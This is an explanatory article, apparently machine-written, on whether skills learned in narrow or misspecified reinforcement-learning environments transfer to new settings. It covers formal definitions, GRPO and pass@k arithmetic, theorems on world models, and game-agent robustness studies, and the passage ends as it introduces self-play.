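# Whether skills learned in a narrow or badly specified training environment transfer to the wider world

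## Training environments and how they differ from the world

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and a training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to train large language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and operate other programs. Most of this training takes place in a simulator, on a fixed set of game levels, or on exam-style questions with known answers, rather than in the setting where people want to use the skill. Whether the skill transfers depends on how the two settings differ.

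When a warehouse robot is trained to fetch parcels, the program that controls it is the agent, and everything the agent interacts with is its environment: the floor plan, the shelves, the movements open to the robot, the physics that determines where each movement leaves it, and the scoring. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as rolling forward, turning or lifting. The environment then gives a reward, a number chosen by the designer, which might be +1 for bringing the right parcel to the packing station and −0.01 for each step. The sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, is the return. With these rewards, a delivery in 20 steps has a return of 0.80 and one in 60 steps has a return of 0.40, so the scoring favours short routes. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise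 the average return, usually by changing the weights of a neural network.

### One decision process, or a collection of them

The standard mathematical description of such a set-up is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives it five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution p(s₀) over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Where episodes have no fixed length, the sum of rewards may not converge, so researchers often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate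 one. A camera shows only part of a warehouse, so the robot faces a partially observable MDP, in which the policy has to work from observations rather than the full state.

A single MDP describes a single warehouse, so it contains no new environment in which to test a policy. Much research stayed within this limit for years. Kirk and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks such as the Atari games test a policy in the same environment it was trained in. Generalisation requires a collection of environments. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines one as a set of models that share their states and actions, with a "context" that determines which model applies. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. These facts stay constant during a visit, and the site may not know them.

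Kirk and colleagues treat the context as a part of the state that stays fixed within an episode. For the warehouse robot, a context might consist of the floor plan, the parcel's position, the grip of the floor and the weight of the load. The context determines the reward function, the transitions, the observations and the distribution of starting states. Only the set of actions is the same across all contexts. A generalisation problem consists of two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing, with no further training allowed on the test set. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, the context is the random seed that generates a level. The usual protocol trains a policy on 200 seeds and tests it on the full range of seeds.

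The difficulty of a test depends on how the test environments relate to the training environments. If the training floors have friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and the loads weigh 1 to 10 kilograms, a test at friction 0.6 with 5 kilograms is interpolation, and a test at friction 0.2 is extrapolation. If slippery floors always came with light loads in training, a slippery floor with a heavy load is an intermediate case, because each value is familiar but the combination is new. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) instead distinguish tests by whether their starting state is "reachable", meaning that some sequence of actions in training could have led to it. A new starting square on a familiar floor plan is reachable, while a new floor plan is not. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will also act optimally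 on every reachable test, but ordinary training perfects a policy's behavior only in the states that a good policy passes through, so the policy may not learn how to act in the rest of a familiar building.

### The generalisation gap and transfer

The usual summary of such a test is the generalisation gap:

Gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

Here π is the policy and R is its expected return, averaged over the given contexts. If each episode either succeeds or fails, R is the success rate. A policy that succeeds on 95% of training levels and 60% of new ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

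On its own, the gap can mislead badly. A robot that drives at random and delivers 2% of its parcels on the training floors will deliver about 2% on new floors too, so its gap is about zero even though it has learned nothing. An easier test set also shrinks the gap or even makes it negative. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend performance on the test contexts as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They see one independent use for the gap, when the eventual setting will differ from the test. A user may then prefer a policy with a lower test score and a small gap to one with a higher score and a large gap, because the small-gap policy's behaviour in deployment should depart less from what the developers observed in training.

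Neither figure shows whether training caused the performance. Transfer is the change that training produces on tasks or environments it didn't include. If the robot already succeeded on 50% of new levels before training, then 60% afterwards is positive transfer of 10 points. If it started at 65%, perhaps because its designers began with a network already trained on other data, the same 60% is negative transfer of 5 points, whatever the policy now scores on its training levels. Measuring transfer means comparing the policy before and after training on the same set of contexts, whereas the gap compares a single policy's performance on two sets. For language models, which start with a great deal of skill, the before-and-after comparison is usually the informative one.

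### How far the skill has to travel

The smallest change from training is a new instance of the same environment, such as another floor plan, another random seed or another algebra problem of the same type. The agent still receives the same sort of observation, has the same actions and pursues the same sort of goal.

A new environment is further from training, because its observations, actions, rules or goals differ from those the agent trained on. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish new tasks within an environment from unseen environments with different background knowledge, observations and action interfaces. For example, an agent trained to shop on a simulated website might have to find and move objects in a simulated household. A held-out environment is one that researchers keep out of training for such a test.

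The contextual formalism, as Kirk and colleagues define it, assumes one fixed set of actions, so strictly it does not cover a move from web forms to household chores. They do use it to cover the move from simulator to physical robot, by treating simulation and reality as one large collection in which every training context is simulated and every test context is real. Whether a change produces a new instance or a new environment therefore depends partly on how one defines the collection. The distinction is even less clear for language models, because their every action is a string of text. What researchers vary also depends on what is easy to build. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and only 19 the dynamics. Rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

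Open-ended use differs most from training. People give a deployed system whatever work they have. Nobody has listed the contexts, there is no distribution from which to sample them, and often no reward function exists to determine whether an attempt succeeded, so the second term in the formula for the gap can't be calculated. This situation is common for language-model agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a paper from Meta, says developers often train these agents on a narrow set of environments and deploy them across a far broader one.

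### Narrow environments and wrong ones

A skill may fail to transfer because the training environment contained too little or because it got something wrong. A narrow environment is correct but lacks variation. For example, a simulator might faithfully reproduce one real warehouse. A policy that amounts to "forward nine, left, forward four" could earn the full return there but would fail in a warehouse with a different layout. This is narrow competence, meaning reliable success that depends on regularities found only in the training environment.

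A misspecified environment differs from the task it stands for in its rules, its reward or its observations. Suppose a robot is trained in simulation to bring a requested parcel to a packing station. The simulated floor may never be slippery, so the policy learns to take corners at speeds that would tip a real robot over. The reward may count any parcel delivered to the station, so the policy learns to fetch the nearest one. Or the simulator may draw the requested parcel slightly brighter than the others, so the policy learns to follow brightness without reading labels.

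*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the MDP into the world (states, actions and transitions) and the task set in it (reward, starting states, discount and time limit), which helps to locate such errors. The floor that is never slippery is an error about the world, and the careless parcel count is an error about the task. Task errors are easy to make even in software. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes test tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, although the automatic checks assumed a particular one. An agent could follow every instruction and still fail. In training, the same flaw would reward an agent for guessing the path correctly.

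Narrowness and misspecification need different repairs. Adding floor plans fixes narrowness, but if none of them has a slippery patch, the policy is still trained only for floors that grip. One way to tell the two faults apart is to test the policy in a real building whose floor plan it trained on. A narrowly trained policy will succeed there and fail in other buildings, while one trained in a misspecified environment may fail even there. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because adding variety can also address an error in the environment's rules. Domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's settings during training, replaces one wrong friction value with a range that may include the right one.

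### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model already has much of its skill when reinforcement learning begins. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train the model to predict text from large collections, then often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further to imitate example answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning then uses a reward in place of the examples. The base model is the model as it stands before the reinforcement learning under study, so it may already have gone through SFT.

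In the simplest environment, the prompt is the only state, the complete answer is the only action, and the episode ends after one step. A grader, also called a verifier, decides whether the answer earns reward. The grader may be a program that compares a final number with the known solution, or it may be another model. Agents that use tools work in environments more like the warehouse, with many steps, a partial view of the situation, actions that change files or web pages, and a reward that may arrive only at the end. Luo and colleagues observe that environments with language, memory or tools often break the Markov assumption. Xi and colleagues handle this by defining the state as all the agent's previous actions and observations.

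Much of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 is informative only relative to how often the model already earns it. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of comparable size to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in DeepSeek's experiments) and gives answer i the advantage

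Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is that answer's own reward. The update makes every token (word or word fragment) in an answer with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less probable. Two brakes keep this in check. The algorithm clips the incentive for any one update to change a token's probability by much, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

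Four answers are enough to see the arithmetic, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
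| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last row contributes nothing, and neither does a group of four right answers. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The reward signal therefore comes only from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which can make the effective training set much narrower than the full list of questions. Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages when the spread is smaller, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses. A lone right answer among 64 has an advantage of about +7.9. Because every token in an answer shares the same advantage, a correct number that the model reached by luck gets as much credit as one that it derived properly. *DeepSeekMath* also includes a variant that scores each reasoning step, but this requires a grader that can judge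 steps.

### Counting successes

Sampled answers vary, so a success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who write it pass@k, give the standard way to estimate it: draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

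1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one right answer in four, the estimate is 0.25 for one attempt, 0.50 for two and 1 for four. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.44 for two attempts, which is too low on average.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds, while Pass@N for large N comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. Pass@N can overstate ability when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. Using a large N also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer afterwards, which users often cannot do. Anthropic pairs Pass@N with a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a model with a 75% success rate per attempt, that probability is about 42% over three attempts.

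An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. If developers train a model with one set of tools and test it with another, they change what it can observe and do, so the model is in a new environment even though the task is the same.

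## Why success in training leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined

Suppose a robot learns to find its charging station in simulated corridors. The corridors vary in length and lighting, and the robot starts at a different spot each time, but the station is always at the east end. Reaching it earns +1 and each step costs 0.01. "Go to the station" and "go east" both earn the highest possible return in every case. They produce the same actions in the same states, so a training algorithm that uses only rewards cannot distinguish them. If the station moves to the west end, a robot that learned to go to the station will still reach it, but one that learned to go east will end up at the wrong end of the corridor.

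Another million corridors with the station in the east would leave the two rules tied. Only a level on which they lead to different actions can separate them. If a share p of all levels does so, the chance that n randomly drawn training levels contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, this is about 13% at n = 200 levels and 0.7% at n = 500. For p = 0.1%, it is still 82% at n = 200 and 61% at n = 500.

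Training has to exclude many wrong rules, such as "go to the brighter end" or "go away from the door". Suppose there are a million of them, and each fails on at least 1% of levels. The chance that at least one of them gets through n levels without failing is at most 1,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 1,700 levels. The number of levels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of wrong rules. But the calculation covers only rules that sometimes fail on the kind of level the designers generate. If the designers never move the station, "go east" never fails, and no number of levels will exclude it.

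A single separating level may not determine which rule the network learns either. Among 200 levels it accounts for half a percent of the average return, and a large network might fit it as an exception, recognising that one corridor by its lighting and going east everywhere else. Tests on fresh levels from the same generator will barely reveal the fault, because with p = 1%, "go east" succeeds on 99% of them. The failures become apparent when someone installs the robot in a building where half the stations are at the west end.

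### What decides which rule a network learns

When two rules earn the same reward, which one the network learns depends on the network and its training history. "Go east" is the simpler rule because a network can follow it with a constant output and without using the camera. The intended rule is much easier to follow when the charging station has a flashing light than when it is a grey box on a grey wall. A network that already recognises charging stations in photographs may also need only a small adjustment to steer towards them. Nobody can work out from the reward function which of these influences will be strongest. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far right, behaved much like the robot that goes east.

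The states an agent visits in training also affect how it behaves elsewhere, even when the set of training tasks stays the same. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) built a small cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of four training tasks starts in a different arm and has its own background colour. Along the shortest route, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so the agent only ever needs to go down on one background and left on another. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) mostly saw these routes and failed when the background had a new colour.

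Extra passages connect the tips of the arms, so an agent that wanders will eventually need every move on every background, and colour will no longer predict which move is right. Explore-Go makes the agent wander by starting each episode with a random number of steps that ignore the reward, and trains it only on what happens afterwards. Agents trained this way generalised to unseen colours. Weltevrede and colleagues concede that a network could still learn a function that fails on a new colour, since no training state contains one. The method also depends on the agent being able to reach the informative states, so it would not help in the corridor, where the agent cannot move the station by exploring.

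Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees about generalisation from the structure of a contextual MDP alone. They offer no proof, but it is easy to construct a case where generalisation fails. Suppose the robot must choose an end of the corridor before it can see either, and that two possible worlds are identical on every training level. In every new corridor, the station is at the east end in one world and the west end in the other. Training provides no evidence about which world is real, and any choice that is right in one is wrong in the other, so every policy succeeds in new corridors half the time, averaged over the two worlds. Any claim that a policy will generalise therefore rests on a further assumption, stated or not, about how the training and test contexts relate or what structure they share.

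### When the best training policy is a poor choice

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show that in reinforcement learning the policy that is best on the training levels can do badly on test levels, even under the common assumption that both come from the same distribution. In supervised learning, where a model predicts labels from examples, this assumption and a suitable model are usually enough for good training performance to carry over.

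Researchers turned image classification into a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names it. A correct answer ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of -1 and the agent guesses again at the same picture. On the training pictures, a network can learn every label, so it never needs a second guess. A policy trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave the same label at every step, so when it misread a new picture, it repeated the wrong answer for the rest of the episode.

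An invented case shows the size of the loss. Suppose the evidence from training makes a new picture 80% likely to be a shirt, 15% a coat and 5% a dress, and an episode allows 100 guesses. An agent that always answers "shirt" has an expected return of 0.20 × (−100) = −20. An agent that works by elimination, trying shirt, then coat, then dress, has an expected return of 0.15 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−2) = −0.25. An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, so it does best by guessing at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives an expected return of about −1.27. Elimination and repetition earn identical training returns if both begin with the correct label on every training picture.

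Ghosh and colleagues describe the general situation as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision process in which the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Start with a prior probability for each environment M that might be the real one, and update it on the training data D to get P(M | D). At the beginning of an episode, draw one environment from this distribution and let the agent act in it without revealing which it is. A policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return at test time:

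J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. The equality holds if the real environment is itself a draw from the prior. In the guessing game, each M is a different assignment of labels to the unseen pictures. The picture may fully determine its label, but the agent's training has not, so the label is in effect hidden.

A good policy under this uncertainty usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. In the corridor, such a policy would go east and turn back if it found no station there. The robot never needs to turn back in training, so this policy gets the same return there as "go east", and training never reinforces the turn.

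The best policy may even use actions that are inferior in every possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which it learns to do perfectly in the training zoos. Training for the highest return leads it to use the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have worked better. Adding randomness to a policy does not reliably fix this, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each state.

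Nobody can compute the full distribution over environments for a realistic task, so Ghosh and colleagues tested a rough substitute called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping resamples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Four policies represent uncertainty very crudely, as the paper acknowledges, so these results are better evidence for its explanation of poor generalisation than for how much accounting for uncertainty can help.

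### What broad competence requires

Other researchers instead assume that an agent performs well across many situations and ask what it must have learned.

The main theorem of *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best possible policy. A causal model records which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effect of an outside intervention. At zero regret the learned model is exact, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

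The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions by mixing interventions in varying proportions and finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. These mixtures determine the probabilities in the model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

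The theorem's assumptions are demanding, because the agent must cope with all mixtures of simple interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorem excludes a few finely tuned environments and covers only tasks in which the decision does not alter the part of the world that determines the utility. This includes assessing a patient's risk but not driving down a corridor. The agent is also told which intervention has occurred, but this makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could ignore the information.

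Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one, then take this action". The number of steps in the list is the goal's depth, and a goal may offer alternatives joined by "or". The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, which makes δ a failure rate relative to a perfect agent. A world model here means an estimate P̂ of the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines a world model with an error of at most

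|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

for each true probability P. Suppose that on a waxed patch of corridor the forward command moves the robot one square with probability 0.8. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06, and at a depth of 1,001 it is at most 0.02. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 must encode the probability to within 0.08 at depth 101. Long goals therefore require an accurate model even of a mediocre agent.

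### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The recovery procedure requires only setting goals for the agent and watching its first move. To estimate the 0.8, a tester offers the robot a choice between two tasks. In both, the robot makes 50 round trips to the waxed patch, each time giving the forward command and noting whether it moved. Its first action commits it to either "succeed at most k times" or "succeed more than k times". The robot cannot control how often its wheels grip, so its choice shows only which outcome its policy treats as more likely.

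| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.29 | 0.71 | more than k |
| 39 | 0.42 | 0.58 | more than k |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | at most k |
| 41 | 0.69 | 0.31 | at most k |

The tester raises k until the agent's choice switches. A perfect agent switches at k* = 40, so the estimate is (k* − ½)/50 = 0.79. An agent with δ = 0.5 can switch only at 39, 40 or 41, so its estimate is between 0.77 and 0.81. Fifty attempts correspond to a goal of depth 101, because each attempt adds two steps and the opening move adds one. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

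The argument applies only to agents that pursue goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model of its environment, because it can know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely that action is to work.

One experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of random behaviour to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. However, these agents planned their actions with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recover a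 model from behaviour when one is there. It doesn't show how well this would work on a large network trained only on rewards.

### Agents that have to remember

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, and the 2024 proof assumes that the agent is told what has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), the agent is not told which of several environments it is in and has to infer this from its own experience.

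Suppose two environments lead through the same junction but require different turns there. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the junction with different memory contents in each. How much the contents must differ depends on how much a wrong turn lowers the agent's return. For example, if the agent always reaches the junction, a wrong turn lowers its return by 0.5, and its overall return is within 0.05 of the best possible, then it can turn wrongly at most 10% of the time in either environment (ignoring discounting). The two distributions of memory contents must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

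Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor ending in a fork, where the "up" and "down" commands are swapped in half the episodes. An agent can discover the swap only by trying a command. Agents with some form of memory reached the right end in 75% to 88% of episodes, compared with 19% for an agent without memory and 100% for a memoryless agent that was told about the swap. When the agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier applied to their internal states could not detect the swap. After they had tried one arm and come back, the classifier detected it with at least 97% accuracy for the agents with memory and 50%, the chance level, for the one without.

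The theorem explains only part of these results. A memoryless agent that picked an arm at random would succeed half the time, so the 19% success rate reflects trouble in training as well as missing information. Training trouble may also partly explain why an agent with both memory and the label succeeded only 78% of the time.

Under another theorem, one can decode the environment's approximate transition probabilities from an agent's memory if that memory suffices to estimate the value of each action for a set of additional goals that probe what happens next. In ForkWorld, a decoder reading one agent's memory mispredicted 17% of the moves at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. But an agent could succeed at the task without meeting the theorem's condition, by remembering which way to turn and little else.

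### From the theorems back to a training run

These proofs all assume an agent that is competent across many goals or environments, and none shows that a particular training run produces one. Richens and Everitt note that rewards earned across many environments create an incentive to learn a causal model, but an agent cannot learn a model that its training data fail to identify. Their example is a classifier trained on features and labels. The data may determine exactly how often each feature accompanies each label but not whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, and the two possibilities call for different adjustments when conditions change. In the corridor, the station is always at the east end, so the data do not determine which of the two matters for charging.

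A perfect training record therefore does not show that the robot contains a model of the building. To apply the theorems, a developer would first have to show that the robot has low regret over many goals or many changes, and that would already be evidence of transfer. The 2025 result requires somewhat less, because its proof needs success only on a limited family of either-or goals. An agent that passed those tests would hold enough information to simulate its environment, and so in principle to plan for untested goals. Richens and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the agent's policy uses that information.

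The inference is more useful for showing that an agent is not competent. If a robot's choices imply that the forward command works 99% of the time on the waxed patch, when the true figure is 80%, the robot cannot be close to optimal on the long goals used in the procedure. A developer could learn this before installing the robot. However, the developer has to compare the implied figure with the one for the real floor, because an agent that is highly competent in a simulator encodes the simulator's probabilities. The less accurate those are for another environment, the worse the agent performs there.

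Even an accurate model would not determine what the robot does when the station moves. A robot that goes to the station and one that goes east can use the same knowledge of corridors, walls and wheels. In the 2025 theorem, the tester gives the agent a goal to pursue. The corridor robot receives no such instruction, and its training rewards fit both goals equally well.

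## Game-playing agents facing new levels, opponents and partners

Researchers have found trained game-playing agents with much the same fault as the hypothetical robot that heads east in every corridor. Games suit such tests because a researcher can change one detail, leave the rest alone and see how the score changes.

### Editing a familiar game

Amidar is an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment, while five enemies patrol the same lines. Touching an enemy ends the episode. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so a memorised sequence of moves can earn a high score.

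Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the game so that they could edit its underlying state, such as an enemy's position, instead of the picture on the screen. They trained an advanced version of DQN on the ordinary game for about 50 million actions, then divided the game's possible states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent's policy leads to from the normal start, off-policy states are those the agent could reach by acting differently, and unreachable states obey the game's rules but cannot arise from the normal start. An agent can do well in on-policy states by repetition, and it may have visited many off-policy states while exploring during training. It cannot have visited an unreachable state, so to succeed there it needs some skill that extends beyond its experience.

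Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states by giving the agent control partway through a game that a person or another agent had been playing, or after 10 or 20 random moves. They produced unreachable states by removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy along its track, adding a line segment, marking up to four segments as already crossed, or starting the player somewhere else.

Marking a segment as crossed brings the agent closer to finishing the level, but in the paper's leading example, marking one segment reduced the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. In games with segments marked as crossed or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed any segments itself. Its network also overestimated future reward in unfamiliar states, so the failure did not show in its estimates.

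The edits might simply have made the game harder, so Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each edited version. The new agents earned 90% of the ordinary score with moved starts and 77% with crossed segments, so both versions remained quite playable. But an agent trained on the version with missing enemies reached only 14% of the ordinary score, although fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the results for that edit are hard to interpret.

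Beginning each training episode with 50 random moves helped most, nearly doubling the agent's reward on the edited games and on positions taken from human play. Explore-Go later used a similar idea. Training until the score stopped rising made the agent slightly worse on the edited games.

These results come from a single game and from learning methods published in 2015 and 2016, but newer agents have the same weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on variations of Atari games, mostly easier than the originals, made by editing the games' memory as they ran. In Pong, the opposing paddle normally follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. One variation freezes that paddle while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent's task stays the same, but agents that had used the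 paddle to locate the ball began to miss. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, another variation stops all the cars.

Every algorithm scored lower on average across about 30 variations of 17 games. IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network than the others, stayed above expert human level on average, but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games chosen for closer study. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels were unaffected by colour changes, but most of them still did badly when the gameplay changed. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games partly because most agents failed on them, so the results show that such failures are easy to find across many games, but not how often an arbitrary edit would cause one.

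### Inside and outside the training range

The Amidar agent trained on a single configuration. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) examined the effect of training on a range of configurations. They used six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a robot run, and prepared three versions of each. The fixed version keeps the physics at default values. The random version draws new values around the defaults for every episode, and the extreme version draws them from outside that range. For the two-legged runner, the factor that scales motor power is 0.9 in the fixed version, between 0.7 and 1.1 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.7 or between 1.1 and 1.3 in the extreme version.

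Interpolation here means training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. Packer and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt concentrates training on the environments where the agent currently scores worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory of recent experience so it can adapt. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks.

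| Method | Trained and tested on fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |

Ordinary algorithms did well under varied physics when training included the variation, but much less well outside the training range. Adding EPOpt improved PPO overall but made it worse on three of the six tasks, and A2C with EPOpt usually failed to learn at all. RL² did poorly even when the physics was fixed, so its low scores are little evidence of whether memory helps an agent generalise.

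The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the pole-balancing task, A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation. On the one-legged hopping robot task, PPO scored 86% on the fixed version, but only 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation. The size of these drops depends partly on the design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

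### How many levels are enough

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels are generated from random seeds. Procgen made it possible to measure how much variety an agent needs in training. Depending on the game, the seed controls the layout, the artwork, and when and where enemies appear. In every game the agent sees a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions, so one training program can run them all.

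Raw scores in such games can flatter an agent. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a policy that could not see the screen and used its score as the zero point for each game. In CoinRun at the hard setting, this blind policy scored 5 out of a possible 10. A raw score of 7.5 there counts as only 0.5 after the adjustment

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min is the blind score and R_max is roughly the best achievable.

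The main experiment trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Every run lasted 200 million steps, so larger sets meant less practice on each level. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels at the hard setting, a number chosen to be near the point where agents begin to generalise. For the easy setting, which is now the usual choice and needs about an eighth of the computing power, they recommend 200. A large gap between training and test scores under this protocol is therefore partly a result of the small number of training levels. The protocol is useful for comparing methods, but the same algorithm may generalise well with 50 times as many levels.

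Once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels often improved scores on the training levels too. In supervised learning, adding examples commonly makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which skills the agent learns on some levels help it on others. They also trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, its average return was zero in all eight.

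Another experiment presented levels in a fixed order, as an Atari game does. Each success led to the next level, and any failure ended the episode. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. Testing them with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general, which the training scores alone would not have revealed.

Performance on new levels improved with network size as well as with the number of training levels. But adding levels does not prepare an agent for changes in something the generator never varies, such as the coin's position at the far right in CoinRun.

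### Opponents supplied by self-play

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment. Developers often train agents through self-play, where the agent plays against copies of itself and so meets stronger opponents as it improves. In an idealised form, self-play in a game with one winner and one loser converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Systems trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, which made it plausible that they had few serious weaknesses.

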